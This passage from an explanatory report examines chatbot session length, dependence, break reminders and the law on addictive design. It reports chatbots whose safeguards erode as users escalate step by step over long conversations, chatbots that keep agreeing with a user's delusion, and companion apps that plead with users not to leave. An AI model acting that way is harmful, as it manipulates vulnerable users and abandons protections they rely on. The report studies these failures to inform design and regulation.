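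The links were weak. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so having less company may have led people to use chatbots more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return. Intensity referred to how far chatbots had become part of someone's everyday life, not how long a session lasted.

None of the four studies tested long sessions against short ones, as the table shows.

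| Study | How long people used the chatbot | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day, then as long as they chose | Voices and topics, assigned at random |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Warmer and colder chatbots, assigned at random |
| Zhao and colleagues | At least 15 minutes a day before the study | Two weeks without AI and one day without it, assigned at random |
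| Zhang and colleagues | As long as they chose | Heavier and lighter users, not assigned |

In a direct test, researchers would give everyone the same chatbot, end some people's sessions after 20 minutes and let the others continue as long as they liked. After a month, the researchers could compare the two groups' loneliness and sleep, and ask the people with a limit whether they wanted to keep it.

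### Measuring chatbot addiction

To estimate how many users have a serious problem, researchers often use questionnaires adapted from addiction research. Users rate how far they agree with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", and a high total suggests dependence. The OpenAI and MIT trial used questionnaires like these, and most participants scored near the bottom of the scale.

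Critics object that such scales can classify ordinary reliance as an illness. One scale includes an item on whether people always need chatbots to be available. A programmer who uses one at work might agree simply because her work depends on it, as it does on electricity. The main American manual of mental disorders lists gambling as a behavioural addiction, but not social media or chatbot use.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, acknowledge this objection but found that the scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots but mostly disagreed with the statements on the existing scales. When asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access, they typically gave the lowest possible answer,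 as did the other respondents.

The 74 people felt dependent because they used chatbots constantly and for everything, and handed over work they thought they should do themselves. One programmer said their coding skills had begun to deteriorate. Few of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. A scale that measures distress and craving will miss this kind of dependence, but one that counts every sign of reliance will include programmers who simply find the tool useful.

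In the survey, people who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had grown more. The length of a single session did not clearly distinguish the two groups. The groups clearly differed on only one of 15 design features, which was how much the chatbot's support for their thoughts and feelings increased their use. These are young people's self-reports, some of them from an internal newsletter for interns, but they fit the interviews with computing students. People who worry about their use of general assistants seem to worry about how often they turn to them.

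*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* suggests that a single scale may be measuring several different problems. It uses posts in online forums to distinguish people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who endlessly pursue one question after another. It warns against both treating everyday behaviour as a disorder and leaving real problems undiagnosed. It also cites a study in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater well-being, so the same level of reliance may mean different things for different users.

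### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

One kind of harm does depend on conversation length. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges because parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

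Part of the explanation may be that the model receives the earlier conversation each time it writes a reply, so anything it has gone along with becomes part of the text it continues. Singh and colleagues describe how this can happen in small steps. A user says something slightly affectionate, the chatbot accepts it, and the user then goes a little further. After enough steps, the chatbot is playing a role it would have refused at the start. Singh and colleagues see the same gradual pattern in cases behind the lawsuits over users' deaths.

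In one benchmark, all eight models were more willing to accept human traits attributed to them and to return affection when the simulated user grew attached than when the user stayed detached, at least according to the main AI judge. Both kinds of conversation could run equally long, so the result concerns what the user says, not the number of messages alone. A two-hour conversation about a mathematical proof, for example, may do little to weaken a chatbot's safeguards.

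These short tests provide little evidence about the hundreds or thousands of messages that some users send. But even a few exchanges can reveal behaviour that a test with one question would miss. Singh and colleagues cite AnthroBench, a benchmark that tests for 14 human-like behaviours in five-exchange conversations. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange.

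The man with the delusion is especially exposed to this risk. Singh and colleagues also cite a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which a chatbot that keeps agreeing can draw even a perfectly rational user further into a false belief. Warning the user that chatbots tend to agree does not reliably prevent this.

For this harm, the length of the conversation matters more than the length of the session. Someone who returns to the same chat for ten minutes a night can build up a very long conversation without a long session. Someone else can spend a whole day with a chatbot in twenty separate chats, each starting afresh unless the chatbot carries over memories from the others.

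### When long conversations are worth having

People who defend long conversations can point to the student, who stays because the chatbot is helping her, and to some evidence about lonely users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, largely because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion had better well-being than students who did not.

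On this view, cutting the lonely man off at half past midnight might take away the best company he has. More generally, the social media experiment suggests that a product can be very valuable to people even if they overuse it somewhat.

But these benefits don't show that the second hour of a conversation is as good as the first ten minutes. The same review describes a study in which texting a chatbot companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting another student did, although the students had met briefly beforehand. We also can't assume that a conversation is valuable, or that the user is trapped, just because the user keeps going. In the British trial, almost a quarter of people became more attached to a chatbot that they liked less and less, but nearly twice as many came to like it more as they became attached.

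The fifth premise remains unproven for most users. Some people use chatbots more than they want to, and giving up AI seems to make people slightly less lonely, but neither finding is closely related to how long each conversation lasts. The premise is more plausible for people whose beliefs or attachments escalate over a long conversation, and they may also be the least likely to say they want it to end.

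Allcott and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of features that make people stay longer. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would be glad to have it next time. This distinction could help settle whether the extra time spent with a particular design is unwanted. A chatbot company could ask users in the morning whether they want closing offers or needy goodbyes switched on that evening, and then act on their answers. If most people who stay late because of a feature would switch it off beforehand, the extra time is unwanted, even if they seem to spend it willingly.

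## Whether an ending can be put back

A company that learned which features people would rather do without could remove them. Adding something that helps people stop is harder, and nearly all the evidence on how to do it comes from feeds.

### Stopping points added to feeds

For *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt and colleagues gave people in the United States and Britain an Android app that detected when they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a pause. The app then responded in one of three ways, chosen at random each time. It could show a pop-up, modelled on the reminders in TikTok and Instagram, that suggested a break and had a button to dismiss it. It could make the phone vibrate in pulses that grew stronger and closer together. Or it could scatter small black spots over the picture, building up to 3,000. The vibration and the spots both took three and a half minutes to reach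 full strength. The main analysis covers 104 people who experienced all three within a week.

After they stopped scrolling, people rated how useful and satisfying the interruption had been, whether it fitted their goals, how in control they felt, and how much they resented it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

| | Pop-up | Vibration | Black spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until people stopped | 7 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds |
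| Average rating | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Ratings dropped among people who scrolled on for longer than | 62 seconds | 66 seconds | 163 seconds |

The pop-up stopped people fastest and had the best average rating. The researchers write that it quickly lost its impact, because ratings dropped after about a minute. But people rated it only after they stopped, so the drop means that those who ignored the pop-up for more than a minute rated it lower than those who stopped sooner, not that anyone's opinion changed. The timing of the drop is also a rough estimate.

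Dismissing the pop-up took one tap, whereas the vibration and the spots made scrolling steadily more unpleasant. If stopping cues worked mainly by adding effort, the pop-up should have done worst. The pop-up's success fits better with the idea that cues work by prompting a decision. The spots may have worked this way too, since in half the sessions with spots, people had stopped by 56 seconds, when fewer than one in ten of the spots had appeared.

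The experiment had no control condition without an interruption, so it can't show how many people would have stopped at that moment anyway. Participants also earned 50 pence for each questionnaire, which appeared only when they stopped, so they had a small incentive to leave the feed as soon as they noticed an interruption. In about 14% of cases, the next long session began within five minutes. The app recorded only sessions that passed the 15-minute mark, so this figure doesn't include shorter visits.

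Impulsive people rated the pop-up well above the spots, while less impulsive people rated the designs about equally. But impulsive people did not stop any sooner after the pop-up than others did, and the difference in ratings weakened when the researchers included participants who had not experienced all three designs. The result for self-control was more robust. People with little self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibration, while people with plenty stopped about equally fast with either. The people who most need help stopping may therefore do better with a plain notice than with a subtle annoyance.

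An earlier experiment, *Scrolling in the Deep*, shows that responses to the same kind of pop-up vary widely. Meinhardt and colleagues recruited Americans who said they sometimes regretted scrolling too much, and 72 of them completed the week-long experiment. They took three and a half minutes on average to stop after the pop-up appeared, but one session went on for another 67 minutes. A few long sessions like that raise the average, which helps explain why it is so far above the seven-second median in the later experiment.

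The sleepier people were, the less they resented the pop-up, but they did not stop any sooner. At home, people in a low mood took longer to stop than people in a good one. Those in a low mood tended to stop sooner if they were also doing something else, such as eating or watching television. The mood findings are tentative, because accounting for combinations of circumstances did not significantly improve the researchers' predictions of when people would stop. Still, the lonely man typing to his companion chatbot at 2 a.m. is sleepy, at home and unhappy, so he might well agree with a reminder and carry on.

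Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, tested a stopping point after every post. They gave 30 students a made-up social media app with 30 posts. Half scrolled freely, while the other half had to choose a reaction, such as "Inspiring!", or press "not interested" before the next post appeared. Afterwards, the students who had to react were much better at telling the posts they had seen from new ones. This may be because they spent longer on the posts, 8.7 minutes compared with 3.3. Eight of these 15 students found the design frustrating, and only three wanted to see it in other apps.

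This experiment can't show whether such a design makes people leave, because every participant had to go through all 30 posts. It does show how the design could backfire, since someone determined to catch up on a fixed number of posts would spend more than twice as long doing it.

### What should carry over to a chatbot

A chatbot already works much like the version of the feed that frustrated those students, because the user has to respond before anything new appears. Writing a message is also more work than choosing one of four reactions. Adding another small obstacle to every exchange would mostly duplicate that effort, and Chai's test of slower replies suggests that the gain would be modest.

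An obstacle at every step also becomes routine, like the end of each spin on a slot machine. Ruiz and colleagues suggest asking for a reaction only every five to ten posts to reduce frustration. In a chatbot, an occasional interruption would also stand out from the pauses that follow every reply.

The pop-up is therefore the more promising design to borrow. But the people in Meinhardt's experiments were scrolling through posts or short videos and lost almost nothing by stopping, because the feed would be just as good an hour later. In a chatbot, the same notice could appear when a student is halfway through a proof, or just after someone has written that their marriage is over. The student would lose her train of thought, and the other person may feel dismissed.

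Fifteen minutes of chatbot use also differs from the 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling in the feed experiments. It might include reading a long answer, trying out the advice and returning with the result. Elapsed time alone doesn't show whether someone is doing this or chatting aimlessly.

Chatbot companies could time reminders better than companies that run feeds. The text of a conversation often shows whether the last answer completed the task, so the software could wait until the task is done to show a reminder. A feed rarely offers such a moment, because one post or video is about as good a place to stop as the next.

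### Break reminders in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, about three months after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. During a long session, a pop-up appears with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button is labelled as a way to leave, though users can still close the app. OpenAI did not state how long a session must last before the reminder appears, and promised to keep adjusting when and how it is shown.

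OpenAI's later announcements about reminders mostly concern teenagers. According to *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT now get reminders more often. The separate version for teenagers that followed in August combines break reminders with cues that ChatGPT is an AI (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

None of these announcements includes figures on the reminders' effects, and there seems to be no published trial of break reminders in any chatbot. OpenAI could run one easily by hiding the reminder from a random share of the people who would otherwise see it. The researchers would have to count both how many people stop and how many return, because some would be back two minutes later. They would also have to ask people the next day whether they were glad of the interruption, because some would have broken off something they needed to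 finish.

For now, the best guess comes from research on feeds, where Meinhardt and colleagues think simple reminders work mainly for people who already want to stop. If that holds for chatbots, reminders could help some people who have lost track of time but would do little for those who are absorbed in the conversation or attached to the chatbot.

Many people would never see a reminder about long sessions, because their conversations are too short. For example, a student who regrets asking for code thirty times a day, for half a minute each time, would not see one.

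### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Another kind of notice tells users that they are not talking to a person. It isn't a stopping cue, because it doesn't mark a point in the conversation or prompt users to consider whether to continue. But companies often pair it with break reminders in their plans for teenagers, and some policies now require it.

Whiteside, who works on suicide prevention, told Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots should always remind users that they are interacting with machines. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that a single disclosure is inadequate and calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, along with a statement that the system has clear limits. That seems reasonable for long conversations, since a notice in the first minute may have little effect after two hours of sympathetic replies.

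Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree, arguing in an opinion paper published in February 2026 that mandatory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. Their main concern, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that a reminder could add to the distress of someone who is already isolated. Laestadius also doubts that reminders would do much to protect people who seek out a chatbot to talk to, since they already know what it is.

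The two researchers also worry that people who are reminded that a chatbot is artificial may confide more intimate things in it, WUWM (2026) reports. These disclosures lack the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. If so, the notice could deepen the conversation and perhaps lengthen it.

Their paper gives governments a reason to test reminders before requiring them everywhere, but because it is an argument rather than a trial, it doesn't establish how often reminders would hurt people. The researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if the wording and timing are right.

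Such a notice would probably also not help the man who believes that number plates carry messages for him, because he is mistaken about the number plates, not about what he is talking to. He might even trust the chatbot more because it is a machine, thinking it has no reason to humour him.

### Limits that users set in advance

People often resent interruptions they did not ask for. Meinhardt and colleagues review studies in which users dismissed timers, disabled reminders and gave up on apps that locked them out, because they felt too controlled. People should resent a limit less if they choose it themselves, and most participants in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues used a tool for setting their own limits when offered one.

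Claude has had optional controls of this kind since July 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) presented them alongside a summary of each user's habits. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose how much time they spend with Claude in a day before a reminder appears. They can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. They can also set quiet hours for particular days. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they set the time aside and must press "Continue" to go on.

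These controls suit the complaints about general assistants better than a session timer does. The break reminder counts time over the whole day, so thirty short visits can together trigger it. Quiet hours take effect before a conversation begins, which is when the computing students had trouble. Ruiz and colleagues cite some evidence for intervening at that point, an experiment by Haliburton and colleagues in which short delays on opening a chosen app increased intentional use over time.

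Claude's limits are weak, however, because users can always continue past them. The limits in the social media experiment could block an app, so the drop in use they produced may not carry over to Claude. Claude's users also have to find the controls in a settings menu without a researcher to guide them. Anthropic's two descriptions contain no figures on how many people use the controls or whether they spend less time with Claude as a result.

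Parents can impose a stricter limit on teenagers. OpenAI lets them turn off voice mode and set hours when ChatGPT can't be used. This prevents a tired teenager from overruling a sensible plan, but the teenager may see the limit much as an adult sees an unwanted lockout.

### Answers that finish

A company could also change how answers end. The simplest change is for the chatbot to stop once it has answered, without offering more. This doesn't interrupt anyone, and people who want something else have to think of it themselves. OpenAI moved in this direction in March 2026, when it cut down on teasers in ChatGPT.

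Removing closing offers would also remove some useful ones. A person who has just learned how to ask for a wolf cut may welcome the offer of a note for the stylist, which they might not have thought to request. Clarifying questions should probably stay, since in the experiment with earbuds and flats they left people with fewer changes to request. A company could test the effect of closing offers by changing a line or two of the system prompt for some users and comparing how long people stay and whether they get what they came for. No such comparison seems to have been published.

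Meanwhile, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October describe three new features that reduce what users have to do to keep an interaction going. ChatGPT can now begin an answer while it is still working, then add more findings without another prompt. In Codex, the company's coding tool, some subscribers see a suggestion for their own next message, which they can accept by pressing Tab. And "dots", agents that continue working on a user's tasks between conversations, have started texting updates to some users.

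All three have obvious uses at work, and nothing in the notes suggests that OpenAI built them to hold people's attention. They show that the pause after a reply is a design choice, and that a company can have good reasons to weaken it. Codex still leaves the user a moment to decide, because accepting a suggestion does not send it. An answer that grows by itself is closer to a feed, although it presumably stops when the work is done.

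A more ambitious idea is for the chatbot to mark the task as done, and Archive of Now's *The Missing Closure Protocol in AI Systems* outlines how. The text is anonymous, and by its own account ChatGPT composed it with a user's input, so it is useful only as a design sketch. When a user writes something like "that's enough", the chatbot would shorten its replies, stop suggesting new tasks, summarise what the user had achieved and declare the session closed. The justification is the Zeigarnik effect, the idea that unfinished tasks stay in people's minds and draw them back.

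Schegloff and Sacks' work on closings suggests a better reason to try a summary. The Chorus workers who kept asking "Anything else?" prolonged conversations because a question calls for an answer. A polite user can read a summary and leave without replying, and it gives the conversation a visible end. But Archive of Now's own advice for long sessions would have the chatbot ask whether the user wanted a break, and some people would feel obliged to reply.

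The chatbot would also have to recognise when a task is over. Meta's assistant, after it was trained on hearts, wished people a wonderful day when they had only said hello. Waiting for the user to signal the end avoids most such mistakes. But then the summary would not help people who never think of stopping. It would only give those already leaving a better goodbye than the companion apps often gave.

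A company that trains its chatbot to get another message would also be working against such summaries, however much users appreciated them.

### Letting the model end the conversation

In every design discussed so far except parents' quiet hours, the user decides whether to go on. Since August 2025, some Claude models have also been able to end a chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution for the model's sake. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter in their own right, but wants to take precautions that are easy to take in case they do. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and in simulations it tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

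Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but can start another immediately or edit an earlier message to take the old one in a new direction. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

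Letting Claude end conversations would therefore do very little about unwanted use. The student with her proof, the lonely man and the man with the delusion are not abusing the chatbot, so Claude would normally have no grounds to end their conversations unless they asked. A user who asked could get the shared goodbye that chatbot conversations usually lack, but could still start a new chat with one click.

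A broader proposal is that chatbots should sometimes end conversations for the user's own good. The man with the delusion is the best case for it. He wants to continue, so he would dismiss a reminder and would be unlikely to set himself a limit. Ending the chat would also discard all the earlier replies in which the chatbot called his examples convincing, unless it carried them over in its memories. If he started again, he might get a more sceptical answer.

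In Mastroianni's study of human conversations, people who would have liked to continue seemed no worse off for stopping, which is some reassurance that cutting people off does little harm. But most of them were chatting with someone they knew or with a stranger in a laboratory, and probably few were in serious trouble.

For someone in distress, the same ending could be cruel. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot, and nobody else, that she is thinking about suicide, and the chat closes. She may feel abandoned and conclude that telling people drives them away. A chatbot can also withdraw without closing the chat, if its replies become shorter and more formulaic as the signs of danger increase. If it gives her a hotline number and then refuses to discuss the matter, it may pass a safety test, but she may still feel dismissed.

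A rule for when the chatbot should end a conversation would have to distinguish her from the man with the delusion by what each had typed. Some people are both deluded and suicidal, and the chatbot could harm them either by continuing as before or by ending the conversation.

A chatbot could instead stay in the conversation and change what it writes. Undark recommends that when a user shows signs of self-harm, despair or psychosis, the chatbot should tone down the conversation, stop mirroring delusions and direct the person to human support. Whiteside told Psychiatric Times that a chatbot could guide people to stop anything that increases the danger, calm themselves with sleep, cold water or paced breathing, and then reconnect with another person or find a healthy distraction. This resembles how people end telephone calls, by turning to something outside the conversation.

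In a crisis, this seems a better default than ending the chat, and Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk is consistent with that. Ending the chat is easier to defend when the chatbot has repeatedly failed to stop encouraging a delusion, because continuing does harm too. Even then, the chatbot should first explain why it is ending the chat and help the person reach someone else. No published trial seems to have compared these responses, and researchers could hardly assign people in a crisis at random to a chatbot that ends the conversation.

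## What the law says about endless feeds and about chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic added break reminders voluntarily and could remove them. Since late 2025, some governments have required chatbots to show reminders, and the European Commission has proposed rules that go further. But most legal decisions about designs that hold people's attention concern feeds, and few of those are final.

### The European findings against TikTok and Meta

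The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to people's physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The DSA doesn't ban infinite scroll, so the European Commission has to show that a company failed to meet these broader duties.

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll and its other attention-holding features could harm users. It also said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

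The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools inadequate because users could easily dismiss them and they added little friction, and its parental controls inadequate because they took time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok would have to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

This criticism of TikTok's tools relies on the effort account of stopping cues, which fits poorly with Meinhardt and colleagues' finding that an easily dismissed pop-up worked. But their experiment lasted only a week, so the Commission may still be right about people who have been dismissing TikTok's notices for years.

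A preliminary finding is a reasoned accusation. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, which can be up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission reached a similar preliminary view about Facebook and Instagram in July 2026, and on 9 November Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* still described both Meta and TikTok as under investigation.

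### A verdict and a settlement in the United States

American courts have gone further, but on different legal grounds. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, over designs that she said had hooked her since childhood. The jury heard that she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media, and saw a 2015 Meta document about keeping teenagers on its apps. In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable and awarded a total of $6 million, Beijing Business Today (2026) reports.

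The verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for how they design a feed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of infinite scroll. K.G.M. also blamed beauty filters and recommended posts for her anxiety about her looks. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and it isn't final because Meta appealed in July, according to AP (2026).

In a larger case, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. About a week later, before any verdict, the states announced a proposed settlement covering claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement is worth up to $16.8 billion, according to court records (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction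 case for up to $16.8B*). Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

The parties settled, so the jury never decided whether Meta's design was unlawful. Meta agreed to changes the states wanted: a "hard cap" on children's daily time, pauses during use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts.

A daily cap would be easy to apply to a chatbot because it doesn't depend on where a page or a conversation ends. Like Claude's optional daily reminder, it would count short visits as well as long ones.

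### Whether the reasoning reaches chatbots

The Commission can't simply reuse its TikTok case against a chatbot company. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public at their request. TikTok does this with videos, but ChatGPT doesn't spread a user's private conversations to the public. A chatbot built into Instagram is part of a service that the DSA covers, and a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. Search engines have similar duties if they are large enough.

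Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions, although the DSA, the AI Act and data protection law might apply to them. The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative practices, but lawmakers did not write it with people's relationships with chatbots in mind, according to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026).

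If the law applied to chatbots, part of the Commission's reasoning would too, because chatbot companies also know how often people open their apps and how late at night they use them. For general assistants, how often people open the app is probably the more useful sign.

Under American negligence law, anyone who sells a product can be liable for failing to take reasonable care, whether or not the product is an online platform. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore a closer precedent for chatbots than the DSA findings are. But the way lawyers have argued the feed cases makes them harder to apply to chatbots. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs challenged the design rather than the posts. They could do this because infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain.

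A chatbot's design and content are much harder to separate than a feed's. When a companion chatbot replies to a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", that sentence is the feature that keeps the user in the conversation. The company can't easily argue that somebody else wrote it, so Section 230 offers less protection. But the company can argue that the sentence is speech, which the US Constitution protects.

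### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament had called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023, according to *Digital Fairness Act*, its overview of the plans. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, put the term "addictive design" into the operative provisions of EU legislation for the first time.

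The Digital Fairness Act would cover chatbots, which fall outside much of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the DSA's ban covers only online platforms, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission could also investigate some large cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

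Article 17 deals with addictive features. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal advises EDRi, a digital rights group that has campaigned for stricter rules. Press reports on a leaked draft, summarised by Cailian Press (2026), said that users should be able to switch off AI functions that simulate a personal relationship to keep them interacting.

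Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the duty covers features that a company designs to encourage compulsive use and those that it could reasonably foresee having this effect. This matters for chatbots because nobody outside the companies knows whether messages urging users to stay when they say goodbye come from training, from instructions or by accident. A regulator would not have to establish the cause if the effect was reasonably foreseeable.

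An off switch is easy to define for a feed, where it could replace endless loading with a "show more" button. In a companion app, the simulated relationship is most of the product, and few people who want a companion would turn it off. A switch that only stopped the app from responding needily when users say goodbye would be more useful. The duty to offer an off switch may largely not apply to general assistants, since a teaser about a haircut doesn't simulate a relationship and is unlikely to make anyone's use compulsive. The teacher who could not get ChatGPT to stop suggesting next steps might therefore still have no right to a switch that worked.

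The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that it rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. She expects the off switches to turn out like cookie banners, where companies made the choice so tiresome that people blamed the law.

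The Netflix experiment points to another weakness of off switches, since most participants did not like autoplay but had left it on. An off switch mainly helps people who look for it, whereas having a feature off by default also helps people who dislike it but never get round to changing the setting.

Two less prominent parts of the proposal could matter more for chatbots than Article 17. The first is a definition of "transactional decision" that would include continuing to use a service, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. EU consumer law already prohibits unfair practices that lead people to make transactional decisions they would not otherwise have made. Under the new definition, misleading someone into continuing a conversation with a chatbot could be illegal even if they never buy anything.

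The other part is a list of ten manipulative designs that the Act would ban in all circumstances. According to Punto Informatico's summary of the leaked draft, the list includes constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they have already made. A companion chatbot that keeps pleading after the user has said goodbye twice might meet that description, if regulators accept that a chatbot's words are part of its interface, but one that asks "You're leaving already?" once probably wouldn't. The list also includes misleading notifications suggesting that someone has contacted the user. Companies could argue that a companion's message doesn't mislead users who know it is an AI.

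According to Cailian Press, the Commission estimates that the whole Act would be worth €13.7 billion a year to consumers, including the value of lost time, and would cost businesses €678 million a year. The benefit depends on how much of people's time online is unwanted, and there is little evidence on that, even for feeds. In its statement on the proposal, ITIF accused the Commission of conflating addiction with attention and engagement.

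The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. Germany had already objected in October that the Commission had not shown why a new regulation was needed. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it is unlikely to affect any chatbot before 2028.

### The European rules for children's chatbots

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, addresses conversations more directly. Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. As Roeingh explains, their makers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games with a built-in chatbot could not switch it on automatically or encourage minors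 to use it.

These rules don't depend on how long a child has been talking to a chatbot. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely on the companion. This fits the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, where attachment grew without long sessions.

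The trial also shows why companies would struggle to comply, since the signs of attachment appeared over four weeks and an afternoon of testing would miss them. Roeingh doubts that anyone can say where ordinary attachment becomes dependency, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

Article 14 would also stop chatbots from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This would make a companion chatbot seem less like someone who knows the child. The exception matters because a chatbot that can't use what a child said about suicide last night could miss the danger today. The rule might protect a child less if they keep returning to one very long chat, unless each return counts as a new interaction.

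Roeingh also criticizes the article for not expressly addressing training, which can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that encourage attachment. The article may still affect training indirectly. If a company trained its chatbot on whether users reply, and the chatbot then encouraged children to become attached to it, the company would have to fix the result, and changing the training might be the only way.

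### Laws that require reminders

New York and California passed the first American laws on companion chatbots, and both laws rely on notices. The table compares them with two other texts that also limit what the chatbot may do.

| Rules | Timed notice | Rules about prolonging the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Tells users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | None |
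| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Tells users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI | None |
| China's rules on human-like AI, as drafted in December 2025 | Suggests a pause after two hours of continuous use | Companies may not obstruct users who want to leave or make dependence a design goal |
| Washington State's HB 2225, as introduced in January 2026 | Reminds users repeatedly that the chatbot is not human | With minors, a companion may not simulate distress or guilt when they try to leave |

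California's break notice copies the remedy that feeds already use. New York's notice doesn't even suggest a break.

Three hours is also a long time, twelve times as long as Meinhardt's team waited before interrupting people. The lonely man who types to his companion chatbot from midnight until 2 a.m. would get no break notice under California's law because he is an adult. A teenager who kept the same hours would get none either, because he would stop an hour before it was due. Under China's draft, the man would get a notice at 2 a.m., just as he finished.

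Both American laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, which may do more good than the reminders. California lets people harmed by a violation sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) also lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the newer laws that restrict companion apps.

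The Chinese and Washington rules on leaving a conversation target the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. These rules are easier to check than a rule against dependency, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot and read the reply. Washington's wording covers a companion that pretends to be hurt, but does not clearly cover one that says it has one more thing to mention, which was the tactic that kept people talking longest in the experiment. China's ban on obstructing users is broader and might cover that tactic.

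As first introduced, California's SB 243 went further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to reply and return more often. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. It also passed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of their safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might ban minors from using such chatbots altogether.

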